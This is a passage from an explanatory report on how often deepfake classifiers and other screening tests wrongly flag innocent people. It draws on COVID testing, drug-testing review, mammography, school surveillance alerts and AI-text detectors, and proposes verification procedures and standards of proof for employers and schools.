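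Gans told Contagion that the number that mattered was 462 false positives out of 903,408 tests, and that the 42% "means little when preventing outbreaks". He was right about the burden on the testing system, which health officials had feared false positives would overwhelm. But his figure is the wrong one for a person who has tested positive and wants to know whether the result is true, and it would be badly wrong for an HR officer judging a flagged video. The programme later dropped routine PCR checks except when a site had a surprising number of positives. Gans suggested that anyone who wanted to be safe could take a second rapid test, perhaps from another manufacturer.

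The employee programme in the second row followed 569 of its positives with another rapid test. The second test was positive in 224 cases, and PCR confirmed 207 of these, or 92%. It was negative in the other 345, and PCR confirmed 328 of these, or 95%. Adding a second cheap test raised the share of positives that were correct from 38% to 92%.

In the same data, PCR found no infection in 345 cases (17 + 328), and the rapid test was wrong twice in 17 of them (5%). Across the whole programme, it wrongly flagged about 0.2% of uninfected people. Someone who had already had one false positive was therefore more than 20 times as likely as other uninfected people to be wrongly flagged when tested. Even so, a repeat test corrected 95% of the false positives. Detection software usually gives an unchanged file the same score every time, so running it again would not correct a false positive.

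### The dispute over English schools

English secondary schools reopened on 8 March 2021, and the government asked pupils to take rapid tests twice a week. Three days earlier, the Royal Statistical Society's *Statement on the need for transparency about information on secondary pupils’ uptake* (2021) had warned that most positives could be false. It gave the example of testing a million pupils, 2,000 of them infected, with a test that detected 40% of infections and wrongly flagged 0.2% of uninfected pupils. The test would flag 800 infected pupils and 1,996 uninfected ones, so 29% of the pupils who tested positive would be infected.

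The warning mattered because a false positive at school could keep a group of healthy children at home, with no way for any of them to overturn it. According to Hughes and colleagues, from 8 to 29 March a positive test taken at school needed no PCR check, and a negative PCR result did not release the pupil or the pupil's contacts from isolation. Pupils who tested positive at home did have to take a PCR test.

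The Department for Education replied that the tests had "extremely low rates of false positives". According to Schools Week, the official false positive rate was 0.32%, but only 0.19% of the pupils' results that secondary schools had reported that term were positive. Since false positives cannot outnumber all positives, the true rate among those pupils must have been lower than the official one, and to that extent the department was right. But its reply didn't address the statisticians' argument, which was about the share of positive results that were wrong.

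Of the secondary pupils' positives in the week of 4–10 March, 48% were checked by PCR, and 62% of those were negative. In the following week 43% were checked, and 55% of those were negative. The checked positives may not have been typical in either week. If they were, about 300 of the 480 positives per million tests in the first week were false, a false positive rate of 0.03%. The Royal Statistical Society had assumed a rate about seven times too high, but it had also overestimated how many pupils were infected, so its warning about the mix of true and false positives held.

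The biostatistician Sheila Bird, one of Hughes's co-authors, complained in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the weekly statistics for NHS Test and Trace (England)* (2021) that the results of the in-school tests took six weeks to come out. PCR had confirmed under half of the positives it checked. The rules had discouraged pupils from taking PCR tests, which would have shown this at the time.

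On 30 March, UKHSA's *COVID-19* (2021) announced that every positive rapid test would again need a PCR check. The government had paused these checks in January, when infection was so common that a positive was very likely to be right. This is the best example among these programmes of an authority changing its procedure as the base rate changed. The announcement explained the change less well, telling readers that as infection becomes rarer "the chance of a false positive result increases", though it "remains unlikely". It should have said that the chance of a positive being wrong increases. Three weeks earlier, a positive had been more likely to be wrong than right.

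Under the restored procedure, a person with a positive result isolated at once and took a PCR test within two days. Contact tracing also began immediately but stopped automatically if the PCR was negative. *Confirmatory testing with a second lateral flow test may mitigate false positives* (2021) had argued for confirming with another rapid test, because waiting for PCR results could delay isolation and spread infection. Both approaches accept some unnecessary isolation after the first result but end it quickly if the second result disagrees.

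Hughes and colleagues studied rapid testing among 12- to 18-year-olds in Cheshire and Merseyside as the share of positive tests rose and fell. In the month when 9.7% of all tests were positive, PCR did not confirm 4.7% of the positive rapid tests. When only 0.3% were positive, it did not confirm 35.3%.

They also found that many pupils never had their positive result checked. About 72% of teenagers with a positive rapid test took a PCR within two days. The odds of doing so were about a third lower for teenagers in the most deprived areas than for those in the least deprived, and about two-thirds lower for Black teenagers than for white ones. So the same safeguard protected some families less than others. An employer that lets flagged applicants clear themselves by supplying an original file or joining a second call from better equipment should expect a similar gap.

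### Drug tests and the medical reviewer

American transport workers, such as pilots and lorry drivers, have much stronger protection from a wrong result. The laboratory first runs a cheap screening test on a urine or saliva sample, then a more specific one if the first is positive. A confirmed positive goes to a medical review officer, a licensed physician with special training, rather than straight to the employer. The eCFR's *Medical Review Officers and the Verification Process*, the current text of the federal rules, sets out what happens next.

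The officer must speak to the worker directly, say which drug the laboratory found and offer a chance to explain it. A worker who has a valid prescription, for example, gets a negative result. The employer normally learns nothing until the officer has reached a decision. If at least three attempts to reach the worker over 24 hours fail, the officer may ask the employer to tell the worker to call back, without mentioning the positive result. The officer must have no financial interest in which laboratory the employer uses. After a verified positive, the worker has 72 hours to ask for a test of the split specimen, the part of the original sample that the collector set aside.

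By contrast, when a deepfake detector flags a job applicant, the interviewer learns of it first and the applicant may never find out.

Under the drug-testing rules, the worker has to prove that a medical explanation exists and gets at most five extra days to do it. The officer must ignore a negative result from a test that the worker arranged privately. The officer must also reject any explanation that isn't medical, such as that someone slipped amphetamines into the worker's drink, even if it is true. The process is very good at showing that a drug was in the sample but does little to establish how it got there. Accusations of forgery have the same weakness, because showing that a picture is fake doesn't establish how the person got it, and it is easier to come by a fake picture innocently than to have a drug in one's urine innocently.

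Treglia, Pallocci and colleagues (2022), in *Policies and Toxicological Screenings for No Drug Addiction*, report the results of 61,008 rapid urine tests at an Italian airline between 2010 and 2019. The rapid test was positive 614 times, and a second test in the laboratory confirmed 424 of those, or 69%. Pilots, the group that used drugs least, had few positives, all of which came from poppy seeds in food or from medicines and other substances that set off the test by mistake.

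Treglia and colleagues call the share of positives that were wrong, 31%, the false positive rate of the screening test. The actual false positive rate is the share of drug-free tests that came back positive, which was 190 out of about 60,600, or 0.3%. Since toxicology specialists confused the two in print, an HR officer reading a vendor's brochure could easily do the same.

After a first positive, the airline's doctor suspended the worker from safety-related duties for ten days, without waiting for the laboratory, and told the employer in writing that the worker was temporarily unfit. If the laboratory found nothing, the worker went back immediately. There is a case for this when the worker services aircraft, but the employer received up to 190 notices about people whom the laboratory then cleared. The American rules normally avoid such notices by keeping the first result from the employer,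 and an employer needs a federal waiver to stand workers down earlier.

A separate American programme covers civilian federal employees. SAMHSA's *Frequently Asked Questions About Federal Workplace Drug Testing* states that an agency does not hear about a positive test that has a legitimate medical explanation. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2023) requires reviewers to report, twice a year, every laboratory positive they changed to a negative, with the reason. Until then, 35 years after first issuing the guidelines, the department had no system-wide way to spot reviewers who broke them. Deepfake screening is starting without any such reporting, though an employer could keep a log of overturned flags at almost no cost.

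### What a false alarm does to people who are ill-informed but not accused

False alarms in breast screening can hurt patients even though nobody suspects them of anything. More than half of American women who have ten annual mammograms get at least one false alarm (see the earlier section on predictive value). How much harm this does is disputed.

Tosteson and colleagues (2014), in *Consequences of False-Positive Screening Mammograms*, interviewed American women soon after screening and again a year later. Those with a false positive were modestly more anxious at first (35.2 against 32.7 on a standard anxiety scale), but the difference had gone by the second interview. They were also more likely than other women to say the experience had made them keener on future screening.

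Brodersen and Siersma (2013), in *Long-Term Psychosocial Consequences of False-Positive Screening Mammography*, found worse effects in Denmark. Six months after doctors ruled out cancer, women with false positives reported changes in inner calm and outlook on life as great as those reported by women with cancer. After three years, they still did worse than women with normal results on all 12 of the study's measures. The Danish questionnaire was designed for this kind of screening, so it may have picked up effects that the American study's general anxiety scale missed.

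Neither result applies directly to deepfake classifiers. A woman called back after a mammogram has doctors who want her to be well and friends who sympathise. A teacher whom colleagues suspect of forging a video lacks this support and may still be under suspicion after an investigation ends without a finding, so the harm is probably no smaller.

### Alerts about guns and self-harm

AI systems in schools have already raised false alarms about students. On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old at Kenwood High School near Baltimore, was eating crisps with friends after football practice when the school's Omnilert gun-detection system, which scans security camera images, flagged his crisp packet as a possible firearm. According to The Banner, several police officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and bent him over the bonnet of a police car to search him, but found only the packet.

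Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* (2025) reports that safety officials quickly decided there was no weapon. The Hub's *AI Mistake Turns Snack Break Into Trauma for Baltimore Student* adds that the district's security department cancelled the alert, but the principal, unaware of this, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for more police.

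The Omnilert incident shows that human review protects people only if the correction reaches everyone who saw the alert, though one incident can't show what share of Omnilert's alerts are right. A meeting monitor that writes flags into candidates' records creates the same risk, because a recruiter may clear an applicant but leave the flag in place.

Gaggle is a program that searches students' school accounts for signs of violence or self-harm. In August 2025 the Associated Press reported on records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms from homework.

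About a third of the alerts were therefore worth attention, a higher proportion than in mammography. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the school does next. If a counsellor talks privately with each student, two needless conversations for each useful one seem acceptable when a suicide is at stake. But the school called students from a photography class to the office because the software had flagged their pictures for possible nudity. Gaggle had already removed the pictures from their accounts, and the students could show that the alarm was false only because some of them had copies on their own devices. The district later adjusted the settings, and a group of students sued over the surveillance.

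An investigator who deletes or quarantines a flagged video could destroy the submitter's defence in the same way, because the original file, with its metadata, is often the only evidence that could prove the flag wrong.

### AI-text detectors at universities

Programs that claim to recognise AI-written essays are the tools most similar to deepfake classifiers. Both score a file for traces of a generator, the generators keep changing, and a positive result is an accusation of dishonesty.

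Vanderbilt University in Tennessee switched off the AI-writing detector made by Turnitin, a plagiarism-software company, in August 2023. Turnitin claimed a false positive rate of 1%. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, so it estimated that the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. The university also objected that Turnitin did not explain how the detector reached its results, and that such programs seemed more likely to flag people writing in a second language.

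Vanderbilt's calculation reasonably leaves out the base rate. Suppose that AI wrote a tenth of the 75,000 papers and the detector caught 85% of those. It would flag 6,375 papers correctly and 675 wrongly, so 90% of its flags would be right. A university that looked only at this predictive value might be satisfied. But the 675 honest students would still be wrongly flagged, and they would find it harder to persuade anyone of their innocence because most flags were right.

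The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025 that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, and had dismissed roughly a quarter of all referrals after investigating. The university called the figures substantially overstated. It stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

Some students had to hand over notes and search histories to defend themselves. One nursing student waited months for the university to clear her, with her transcript marked as incomplete while she applied for graduate jobs.

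The quarter of cases that the university dismissed is a poor estimate of the share of accusations that were false. The university had no equivalent of PCR to settle the truth, so its panels might have found against an honest student who had kept no drafts or cleared a dishonest one with good excuses. Some of the referrals also began with a lecturer's suspicion and not with a detector. Without a second test, the share of cases that an institution dismisses depends as much on how its panels behave as on how often its software is wrong.

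### Where the comparison breaks down

Forgers and spies, unlike tumours, adapt to the methods used to detect them. The National Research Council expected spies to use countermeasures against the polygraph, and laboratories check urine for bleach and dilution because some people try to cheat drug tests.

Cheating of this kind mostly lowers the detection rate without changing the false positive rate. If forgers learned to halve the stronger classifier's detection rate, from 90% to 45%, it would catch 22 or 23 of the 50 fakes among the 10,000 screened files and still flag 199 genuine files. The share of flags that are correct would fall from 18% to about 10%. The people flagged would increasingly be honest submitters and forgers who hadn't tried to avoid detection.

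Deepfake disputes also differ from cancer screening because someone may want a false positive. A guilty person benefits when a classifier flags a genuine recording as fake, and may try to bring that about.

Deepfakes also change, so a classifier's detection rate shows only how well it caught fakes from older generators. Morphine, by contrast, is the same molecule it was in 1988, so a laboratory can keep improving one test for it. Infection rates changed quickly too, but England had random surveys that measured them every few weeks, and the government could bring back PCR checks when infection became rare. Schools and employers have no such survey for fakes, so they can't know when a flag has become less trustworthy.

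The biggest difference is that deepfake classifiers have no definitive second test. PCR, mass spectrometry and biopsy work on different principles from the cheap tests that precede them, and are much more reliable. They protect people who were wrongly flagged and show how often the first test is wrong. Without PCR, nobody would have known that most of the English pupils' positives were wrong, or that two Canadian workplaces had a faulty batch of tests. Polygraphs and AI-text detectors have no such second test, and in both cases the people who studied the error rates most closely decided that institutions should not rely on the tool.

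The medical programmes are still relevant. They provide the strongest evidence that, when the target is rare, false positives can outnumber true ones even with an excellent test. A false positive rate of 0.05% is far better than any deepfake detector has demonstrated on the recordings an employer would test, so a detector would have the same problem at a similarly low base rate.

Breast cancer screening also differs from deepfake scanning in who benefits. A woman with a true positive benefits because she gets treatment early. An honest applicant gains almost nothing from being scanned and a dishonest one only loses, while the employer and other people benefit. Patients can therefore reasonably accept many false alarms for themselves, but an employer that accepts them exposes its applicants to harm for the benefit of others. Women can also decline a mammogram without a penalty, and the 1988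 polygraph law gave most private-sector employees the same right to refuse lie detector tests. That law gives no comparable protection to an applicant who refuses a video scan.

Institutions can use more of the drug-testing model in some disputes than in others, and in hiring they can use most of it. An employer can usually establish an applicant's identity some other way, so a reviewer outside the hiring team could receive the flag, speak to the applicant, check a document or arrange a second call, and tell the interviewer only if the applicant is an impostor. The experience of the COVID programmes is a reason to keep any interim measure short and reverse it automatically, and the Kenwood case is a reason to check that the reversal has reached everyone.

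The hotel cleaner's recording is harder to check, because no laboratory test can confirm a deepfake the way identifying a molecule confirms a positive drug test. Her case is closest to the polygraph, where the committee advised treating a positive result as a reason to investigate and never as grounds for acting against the employee.

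## Second tests and human review

No laboratory can determine whether the hotel cleaner's recording is fake, but HR can run a second classifier, ask a person to listen, or look for evidence outside the recording. Each check adds less the more often it is wrong about the same recordings as the first classifier.

### Requiring two flags

Among the 10,000 screened files, the stronger classifier flagged 45 fakes and 199 genuine files. Suppose the office runs a second classifier with the same error rates on those 244 files and acts only on files that both flag. If the two classifiers' errors are independent, the second flags 90% of the 45 fakes (40.5 on average) and 2% of the 199 genuine files (about 4). About 91% of the files flagged twice are then fake (40.5 of 44.5), up from 18% of those flagged once.

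The result of that calculation depends mostly on the assumption that the two classifiers make independent errors. If the second classifier repeats half of the first one's false flags, 99.5 genuine files still get two flags, and only 29% of the double flags (40.5 / 140) are correct.

| Share of the first classifier's false flags that the second repeats | Fakes with two flags | Genuine files with two flags | Share of double flags that are right |
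|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 40.5 | 4 | 91% |
| 10% | 40.5 | 20 | 67% |
| 20% | 40.5 | 40 | 50% |
| 50% | 40.5 | 99.5 | 29% |
| 100% | 40.5 | 199 | 17% |

The likelihood ratio of the second flag is the share of the first classifier's correct flags that the second repeats, divided by the share of its false flags that the second repeats. If the second classifier repeats 90% of the correct flags and half of the false ones, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, far below 45. The second vendor may be right that its product flags 2% of genuine recordings, but that rate doesn't apply here, because the only genuine recordings the office gives it are those the first classifier wrongly flagged.

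Requiring two flags also lets more fakes through, which is bad for the people they depict. The first classifier alone misses 5 of the 50 fakes, and the pair misses 9.5. An office can therefore require both flags before it suspects a submitter of forgery, and require that neither classifier flagged the file before it disciplines the person depicted. Among the 100 disputed recordings, 4% of the files that the stronger classifier leaves unflagged are fake. If two classifiers that strong made independent errors, about 0.4% of the files that neither flagged would be fake. The real figure would be higher, because both would probably miss the output of a generator that is new to them.

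### Why classifiers make the same mistakes

Classifiers trained on the same public collections learn the same accidental differences between fake and genuine recordings. Even those trained differently can make the same mistakes. For example, the three speech detectors normally relied on different cues, but all of them mistook heavily compressed speech for synthetic speech. Software engineers found decades ago that independently written programs also fail together far more often than chance would predict.

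*Fusion Under Component Failure*, published in September 2026, draws that comparison after testing an ordinary combination of three free image detectors. One of them, AIDE, comes in three versions trained on different fakes, so the system produces five scores, which another model combines into one verdict. The team tested the system on 1,000 photographs of real faces and 1,000 faces made by StyleGAN, a generator from 2019.

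| | Real faces flagged | Fakes caught | Accuracy | Share of flags right if 50% are fake | Share right if 1% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 7 of 1,000 | 901 of 1,000 | 94.7% | 99% | 57% |
| Combination | 66 of 1,000 | 960 of 1,000 | 94.7% | 94% | 13% |

The two are equally accurate, but at a base rate of 1% about seven in eight of the combination's flags are wrong.

Simpler ways of combining the scores did even worse. A majority vote was 86% accurate, and a rule that flags an image whenever any member does was 72% accurate. One member wrongly flagged 396 of the real faces, so that rule wrongly flagged them too.

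The comparison is a little unfair to the combination. The best single detector had trained on the output of a close relative of StyleGAN, and an office would not know in advance which detector will suit its fakes. The team also used the default threshold for both, though a higher one would have cut the combination's false flags. Accuracy rose to 98% when the team refitted the weighing model on the same kind of faces. Even then, the published figures imply a likelihood ratio of 49, so only about a third of the combination's flags would be right at a 1% base rate.

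All these numbers probably make the detectors look better than they are. In the images that the team checked, every real face had one JPEG compression setting and every fake had another, so the detectors may have been responding partly to compression. On a second set of 80 screenshots, the kind of image a school usually receives, neither the individual detectors nor their combination did reliably better than guessing.

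Two versions of AIDE gave different verdicts on 14% of the faces in the study, compared with 34% for the average pair of scores, so training the same design on different fakes produced less independence than using a different design. All three versions also failed to score an image one pixel wide and one pixel high because they prepare images in the same way. One of the other detectors failed too. The only detector still working put the chance that the image was AI-made at about 2%, but the combined system reported 99.85%. Requiring scores from at least two differently built detectors before giving a verdict would have prevented this, and buyers could ask vendors whether their products have such a rule.

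Vendors seldom say which models they use, so an office that wants a second classifier has to measure how often both products wrongly flag the same recordings. It can run both on recordings it knows to be genuine and count how many of the first one's false flags the second repeats. If the first has a false positive rate of 2%, 300 genuine recordings give only about six false flags, too few to tell 10% overlap from 50%. Getting 40 false flags would take around 2,000 genuine recordings.

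### How well people judge recordings

Human review, the usual answer to doubts about software, can be unreliable. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, which found that people's unaided accuracy can be close to chance. The meta-analysis also found that people identify manipulated videos less well than genuine ones, and that brief training or feedback helps only modestly.

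In their own experiment, in October 2025, Soprano and colleagues paid online workers to judge 96 videos, with ten workers judging each video. The workers rarely called a genuine video fake but missed many fakes. Pooling the ten votes gave more consistent verdicts but couldn't recover fakes that most of the workers had missed, another example of correlated errors. In a pilot, workers missed more fakes in longer sessions, so the researchers cut each session from eight videos to four. An HR officer reviewing 244 flagged files in an afternoon has little reason to expect better accuracy at the end than at the start.

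In *What I See is What I Hear*, Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) showed 30 clips each to 80 people in person. Hearing participants called 11.2% of the genuine clips fake and were right about 88% of all clips. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants, including cochlear implant users, called 29.7% of the genuine clips fake. If a workplace has whoever is on duty judge a clip, the false positive rate may therefore vary nearly threefold depending on the reviewer.

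In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake—And Neither Can Your Brain Nor Eyes*, Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people a task closer to an interviewer's. Each watched 104 silent clips and said whether each clip showed the person the researchers had named or introduced beforehand. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about deepfakes. Participants rejected 11.8% of the genuine clips and accepted 26.7% of the manipulated ones.

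Participants rejected fewer genuine clips but accepted more fakes when they knew the face. With celebrities, they rejected 9.6% of genuine clips and accepted 31.9% of fakes. With people they had met only in a short introductory video, they rejected 28.2% of genuine clips and accepted 20.4% of fakes. Only three actors supplied the unfamiliar faces, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the direction is plausible. An interviewer who has seen a candidate's photograph once is also judging an unfamiliar face, and is more likely to turn away a real candidate than someone who knows the candidate's face well.

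Neither experiment used trained examiners. The investigator in the test by Rettinger and colleagues did better, but worked with still photographs and had no software verdict that could influence the decision.

### When a human check is a second test

Suppose a reviewer who does not know the verdicts looks at the office's 244 flagged files. The next table applies the error rates from the two experiments. It uses a detection rate of about 87% for the hearing participants, which their overall accuracy implies.

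| Reviewer | Fakes upheld (of 45) | Genuine files upheld (of 199) | Share of upheld flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As accurate as the hearing participants | 39 | 22 | 64% |
| As accurate as people judging unfamiliar faces | 36 | 56 | 39% |
| As accurate as the hearing participants, but simply agrees with the software half the time | 42 | 111 | 28% |

A careful reviewer who hasn't seen the classifier's verdict raises the share of correct flags from 18% to 64%. If the same reviewer sees the verdict and goes along with it half the time, most of the benefit disappears. The rates are borrowed, and the first two rows assume that people and software err independently. That assumption is optimistic, because a blurred face or a voice altered by noise-reduction software can lead both to flag genuine media as fake.

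The half in the last row is an invented figure, but software does sway human reviewers. Soprano and colleagues describe work by Groh and colleagues in which people and a model together could outperform either alone, but misleading model output could push people into wrong answers. Pasternak and colleagues cite evidence that a general warning about manipulated content may make viewers more likely to call a genuine clip fake without making them better at spotting fakes. A flag is a warning about one particular file, so it probably has at least as much effect.

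A human check is a second test only if the reviewer could have disagreed with the classifier on grounds separate from its score. The reviewer should write down a judgment before seeing any score. Mixing flagged files with unflagged ones also helps, because a reviewer who receives only flagged files can infer the classifier's result. If a reviewer sees "High" beside a file, then looks for something odd around the mouth and finds it, the reviewer has only endorsed the first test's result.

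The office can check for this in its own records. A reviewer as good as the hearing participants would overturn about three-quarters of the 244 screening flags, since most of them are false. If the log shows that the reviewer overturned only 5%, the review is adding almost nothing. A low overturn rate would be much weaker evidence of poor review for disputed files, because 95% of the stronger classifier's flags there are right and a good reviewer should uphold most of them.

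### Evidence outside the recording

Even a skilled reviewer examines the same recording as the software, so a weak microphone or a beauty filter can mislead both. Evidence from outside the recording is more likely to be independent because these problems don't affect it.

A reviewer would naturally start with the original file on the device that recorded it. The phone may hold other clips from the same minutes, and the cleaner's phone may still have the recording from before she ran the noise-reduction app. If that recording contains the same words, the app's changes to the sound no longer matter much. Reviewers can use a message log to find when a clip first appeared and who sent it to whom. Someone who was present can say whether the event took place, as did the teammate who swore she was in the room when a friend filmed the vaping video.

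A witness's account enters the odds calculation like any other test result. Suppose a colleague with no stake in the dispute would confirm 80% of real incidents and 5% of invented ones. A confirmation then divides the odds of a fake by 16. For the warehouse worker's flagged video, it lowers the probability from 18% to 1.4%. For a flagged recording from the disputed group, it lowers the probability from 95% to 55%, which leaves the question open. These figures are invented, and a confirmation from a friend of the worker should divide the odds by less.

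### Signed provenance records

Some cameras and editing programs attach a signed record of a file's origin. The main standard is C2PA, whose records are called Content Credentials. Software can use the signature to check whether anyone has altered the file since it was signed. When such a record survives, it is much better evidence than a classifier's score.

A file's provenance record often doesn't survive a screenshot, crop or re-encoding. *Fusion Under Component Failure* notes that the scheme covers only generators whose makers cooperate, and Pasternak and colleagues add that it depends on adoption at every stage a file passes through. In their paper on deepfake fraud, Ho and colleagues point out that a record establishes a file's origin but not the intent behind it. An untampered camera can also attach a valid record to a photo of a screen showing a fake.

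Missing provenance is therefore almost no evidence of a fake. Suppose 3% of the genuine recordings that reach an office still carry a signed provenance record and none of the fakes do. The likelihood ratio for a missing record is then 1 / 0.97, or 1.03, which raises a disputed file's chance of being fake from 30% to 31%. If 90% of genuine recordings arrived with their records intact, the likelihood ratio would be 10, and a missing record would need an explanation. Far fewer genuine recordings reach schools and employers with their records intact, especially clips that have been shared in a group chat.

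### A question for the caller: Ferrari

During a live call, the institution can ask the caller for new evidence. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) describes how an executive at the carmaker received WhatsApp messages in July 2024 that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The messages came from an unfamiliar number, mentioned a big acquisition and asked for discretion. In a phone call that followed, the caller convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent and said the deal might run into trouble connected with China and needed a currency hedge.

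The executive noticed faint mechanical intonations in the voice and said he needed to verify the caller's identity. He asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The call ended at once. The account comes from unnamed people familiar with the episode, and Ferrari declined to comment.

The caller's voice made the executive suspicious, but the answer to the question was stronger evidence. Suppose the real Vigna would remember the title 95% of the time and an impostor would guess or know it 1% of the time. A wrong answer then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.05, or about 20, in favour of an impostor, and a right answer divides the odds of an impostor by 95. The question worked because the exchange was recent and private. A question about his favourite football team would have been a poor choice, as would one about anything in an email account that the attacker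 might have read.

Ho and colleagues argue from the case that checks of this kind should be easy to use at the moment of doubt, which they prefer to giving someone a confidence score in the middle of a call. They also suggest looking at how a caller behaves, for instance whether he resists verification or combines urgency with secrecy. But legitimate bosses are sometimes hurried and secretive too, and nobody has yet shown that reviewers can label such behaviour consistently. A call-back doesn't require judging the caller's manner or having a recording of the conversation.

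### A condition of the job: Tokyo

In March 2026, an applicant who gave his name as Kefumi Yoshitake interviewed with a Tokyo IT company. According to AI Incident Database's *‘Fake Applicants’ with AI-Made Faces* (2026), he said that he had grown up in the United States, that his Japanese was poor and that he wanted to work remotely from overseas. When the interviewer said that the job required commuting, he excused himself, about two minutes into the interview.

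His departure proved little, since many honest applicants drop out when they learn that a job isn't remote. Stronger evidence came later. His résumé listed native Japanese and linked to the profile page of Kenbun Yoshii, the head of another IT company, whose education and career matched the résumé. Yoshii watched the interview video and said that someone appeared to have used AI to copy his face from public pictures. When he asked about it online, many people replied that someone of the same name had applied to their companies.

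The Yomiuri newspaper then had three organisations analyse the video. Their findings ranged from a "possibility" of generative AI to "almost certainly a forged video". The evidence from the résumé and from Yoshii had already made a fake likely, so even the weakest finding is believable here, though it wouldn't be for a random applicant. The press has linked the case to North Korean workers who take remote jobs under false identities, but the reporting doesn't establish that link, according to the AI Incident Database's *Purported Deepfake Applicant Reportedly Impersonated Tokyo IT Executive Kenbun Yoshii* (2026).

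The interviewer was lucky that the profile led to a real person who could deny it. The New York State Bar Association's *Addressing the Threat of Fake Job Candidates* describes impostors who invent an online profile, its history of activity, a résumé and a cover letter. Four matching documents are only one piece of evidence if the same person made them all. An employer learns more from a source the applicant didn't supply, such as a university registry or a former employer's switchboard.

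### A procedure for a disputed recording

The order below puts the evidence most likely to disappear first and the classifier late, so that its verdict can't colour the rest.

1. Ask the submitter to keep the original file and the device, take a copy, and delete nothing. This settles which file is in dispute. It does not show that the file is genuine.
2. Write down exactly what the parties disagree about, such as who spoke or who was in the room. This settles which kinds of editing would matter. It can't show whether anyone did any.
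3. Trace the file through the device, the message logs and any signed record. This can settle when the file existed and who passed it on, and sometimes which camera or program made it. A gap in the trail settles nothing, and the first person to share a fake may not be its maker.
4. Speak to witnesses and check rotas, door logs and other footage. These can show that an event could not have happened as recorded, or that it did. They rarely settle the exact words that two people exchanged alone.
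5. Ask someone who has not heard about any flag to watch or listen to the recording. This may turn up an obvious joke or a crude fake. An impression that the recording seems odd, or seems fine, is weak evidence.
6. Run a classifier on the original, and a second one of a different design if the office has measured their overlap. The results shift the odds by an amount that depends on how each performs on similar recordings. They cannot settle the dispute alone or identify a forger.
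7. Record the finding as genuine, fake or unresolved, with reasons. An unresolved recording doesn't settle the underlying complaint, and the office still has to decide that on the other evidence.

For the hotel cleaner, steps 3 and 4 may produce the unedited audio and a rota showing the manager on her floor at the relevant time. If they produce nothing, the accurate entry is "unresolved."

### A procedure for a flagged live caller

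A caller who claims to be a colleague has a history with the firm that the firm can use.

| Step | What it can settle | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hold back the money, data or access, and stay polite | The caller gets nothing before a check | Whether the caller is real |
| 2. Ask about a recent private exchange | A caller who can't answer, or who hangs up, is probably an impostor | Real people forget, and an impostor may have read the person's messages |
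| 3. Hang up and ring a number from the firm's own directory | Whether the real person made the request | Much, if an attacker controls that phone |
| 4. Have a second colleague approve any large payment after making a separate check | One deceived employee can't complete the fraud | Much, if the colleague relies on the same call |

Steps 2 and 3 don't work for a job applicant, who has no private history with the employer and no number in its directory. Asking the applicant to turn sideways or wave a hand used to expose many deepfakes, but Ko Echizen, an information security professor at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, told the Yomiuri that this is no longer reliable. He recommends combining in-depth professional conversation with several forms of authentication. The interviewer should finish the interview and ignore the flag when assessing the answers.

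The employer should then check every finalist's identity before making any offer, in person or through sources the applicant did not supply. Checking everyone means the employer doesn't have to invent a reason for checking the flagged applicant. The check can show whether the applicant is the person named in the documents. To show that the same person sat the interview, someone has to compare the two, for example by asking again about an answer the applicant gave earlier. If the applicant passes, the employer needs to remove the flag from the candidate's record and tell everyone who saw it. At Kenwood High School, the principal acted on a gun alert without knowing that security staff had cancelled it.

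## What a flag can prove against a person

After finishing its checks, a school or employer still has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. Lawyers call the required strength the standard of proof. More serious actions usually need stronger evidence, so a flag can be enough to ask someone a question but not enough to punish them.

### Three standards of proof

Reasonable suspicion permits someone to investigate further. In New Jersey v. T.L.O. (1985), the US Supreme Court let public school staff search a student's belongings if they had reasonable grounds to expect to find evidence of wrongdoing. In Safford v. Redding (2009), the Court described this standard as a "moderate chance" of finding such evidence, but neither decision gives a percentage.

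A finding of misconduct usually requires that the misconduct more likely than not happened. American lawyers call this standard the preponderance of the evidence, and British lawyers call it the balance of probabilities. Head teachers in England apply it when they exclude a pupil.

Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard. It has no official number, but American judges surveyed about it put it at about 75% probability on average. US labour arbitrators often require it when an employer dismisses someone for dishonesty. The federal regulations on sexual harassment in schools, which can cover a deepfake nude of a classmate, let a school choose either standard if it uses the same one for pupils and staff.

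The next table compares these standards with the predictive values calculated earlier. The third column multiplies each predictive value by 0.63, the earlier invented figure for the chance that someone who submits a fake both made it and meant to deceive.

| Flag | Chance the file is fake | Chance the submitter forged it to deceive | What the number could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger classifier, screened file | 18% | 12% | Asking for the original file |
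| Weaker classifier, screened file | 2% | 1% | Almost nothing |
| Stronger classifier, disputed file | 95% | 60% | Forgery more likely than not |
| Weaker classifier, disputed file | 63% | 40% | A fake more likely than not, but no finding against the submitter |

No flag in the table is clear and convincing evidence that the submitter committed forgery. The 18% flag may well amount to a moderate chance of finding evidence. But the Supreme Court also limits how intrusive a school search may be, and an 18% chance is a much better reason to ask a pupil for a file than to read her messages.

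In a dismissal case, the legal test may cover only how the employer reached its conclusion. An English employment tribunal asks whether the employer genuinely believed in the misconduct, on reasonable grounds, after a reasonable investigation. The employment lawyer Tracey Diamond describes a similar protection for American employers, and told Dunham that they should bring in outside experts when an investigation could end in dismissal. Job applicants have even less protection, since an employer can generally reject them without proving anything, as long as it doesn't discriminate illegally.

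### The argument that 51% is enough

An HR manager with a flag on a disputed file might reason as follows:

1. The company can make a finding if a fact is more likely true than not.
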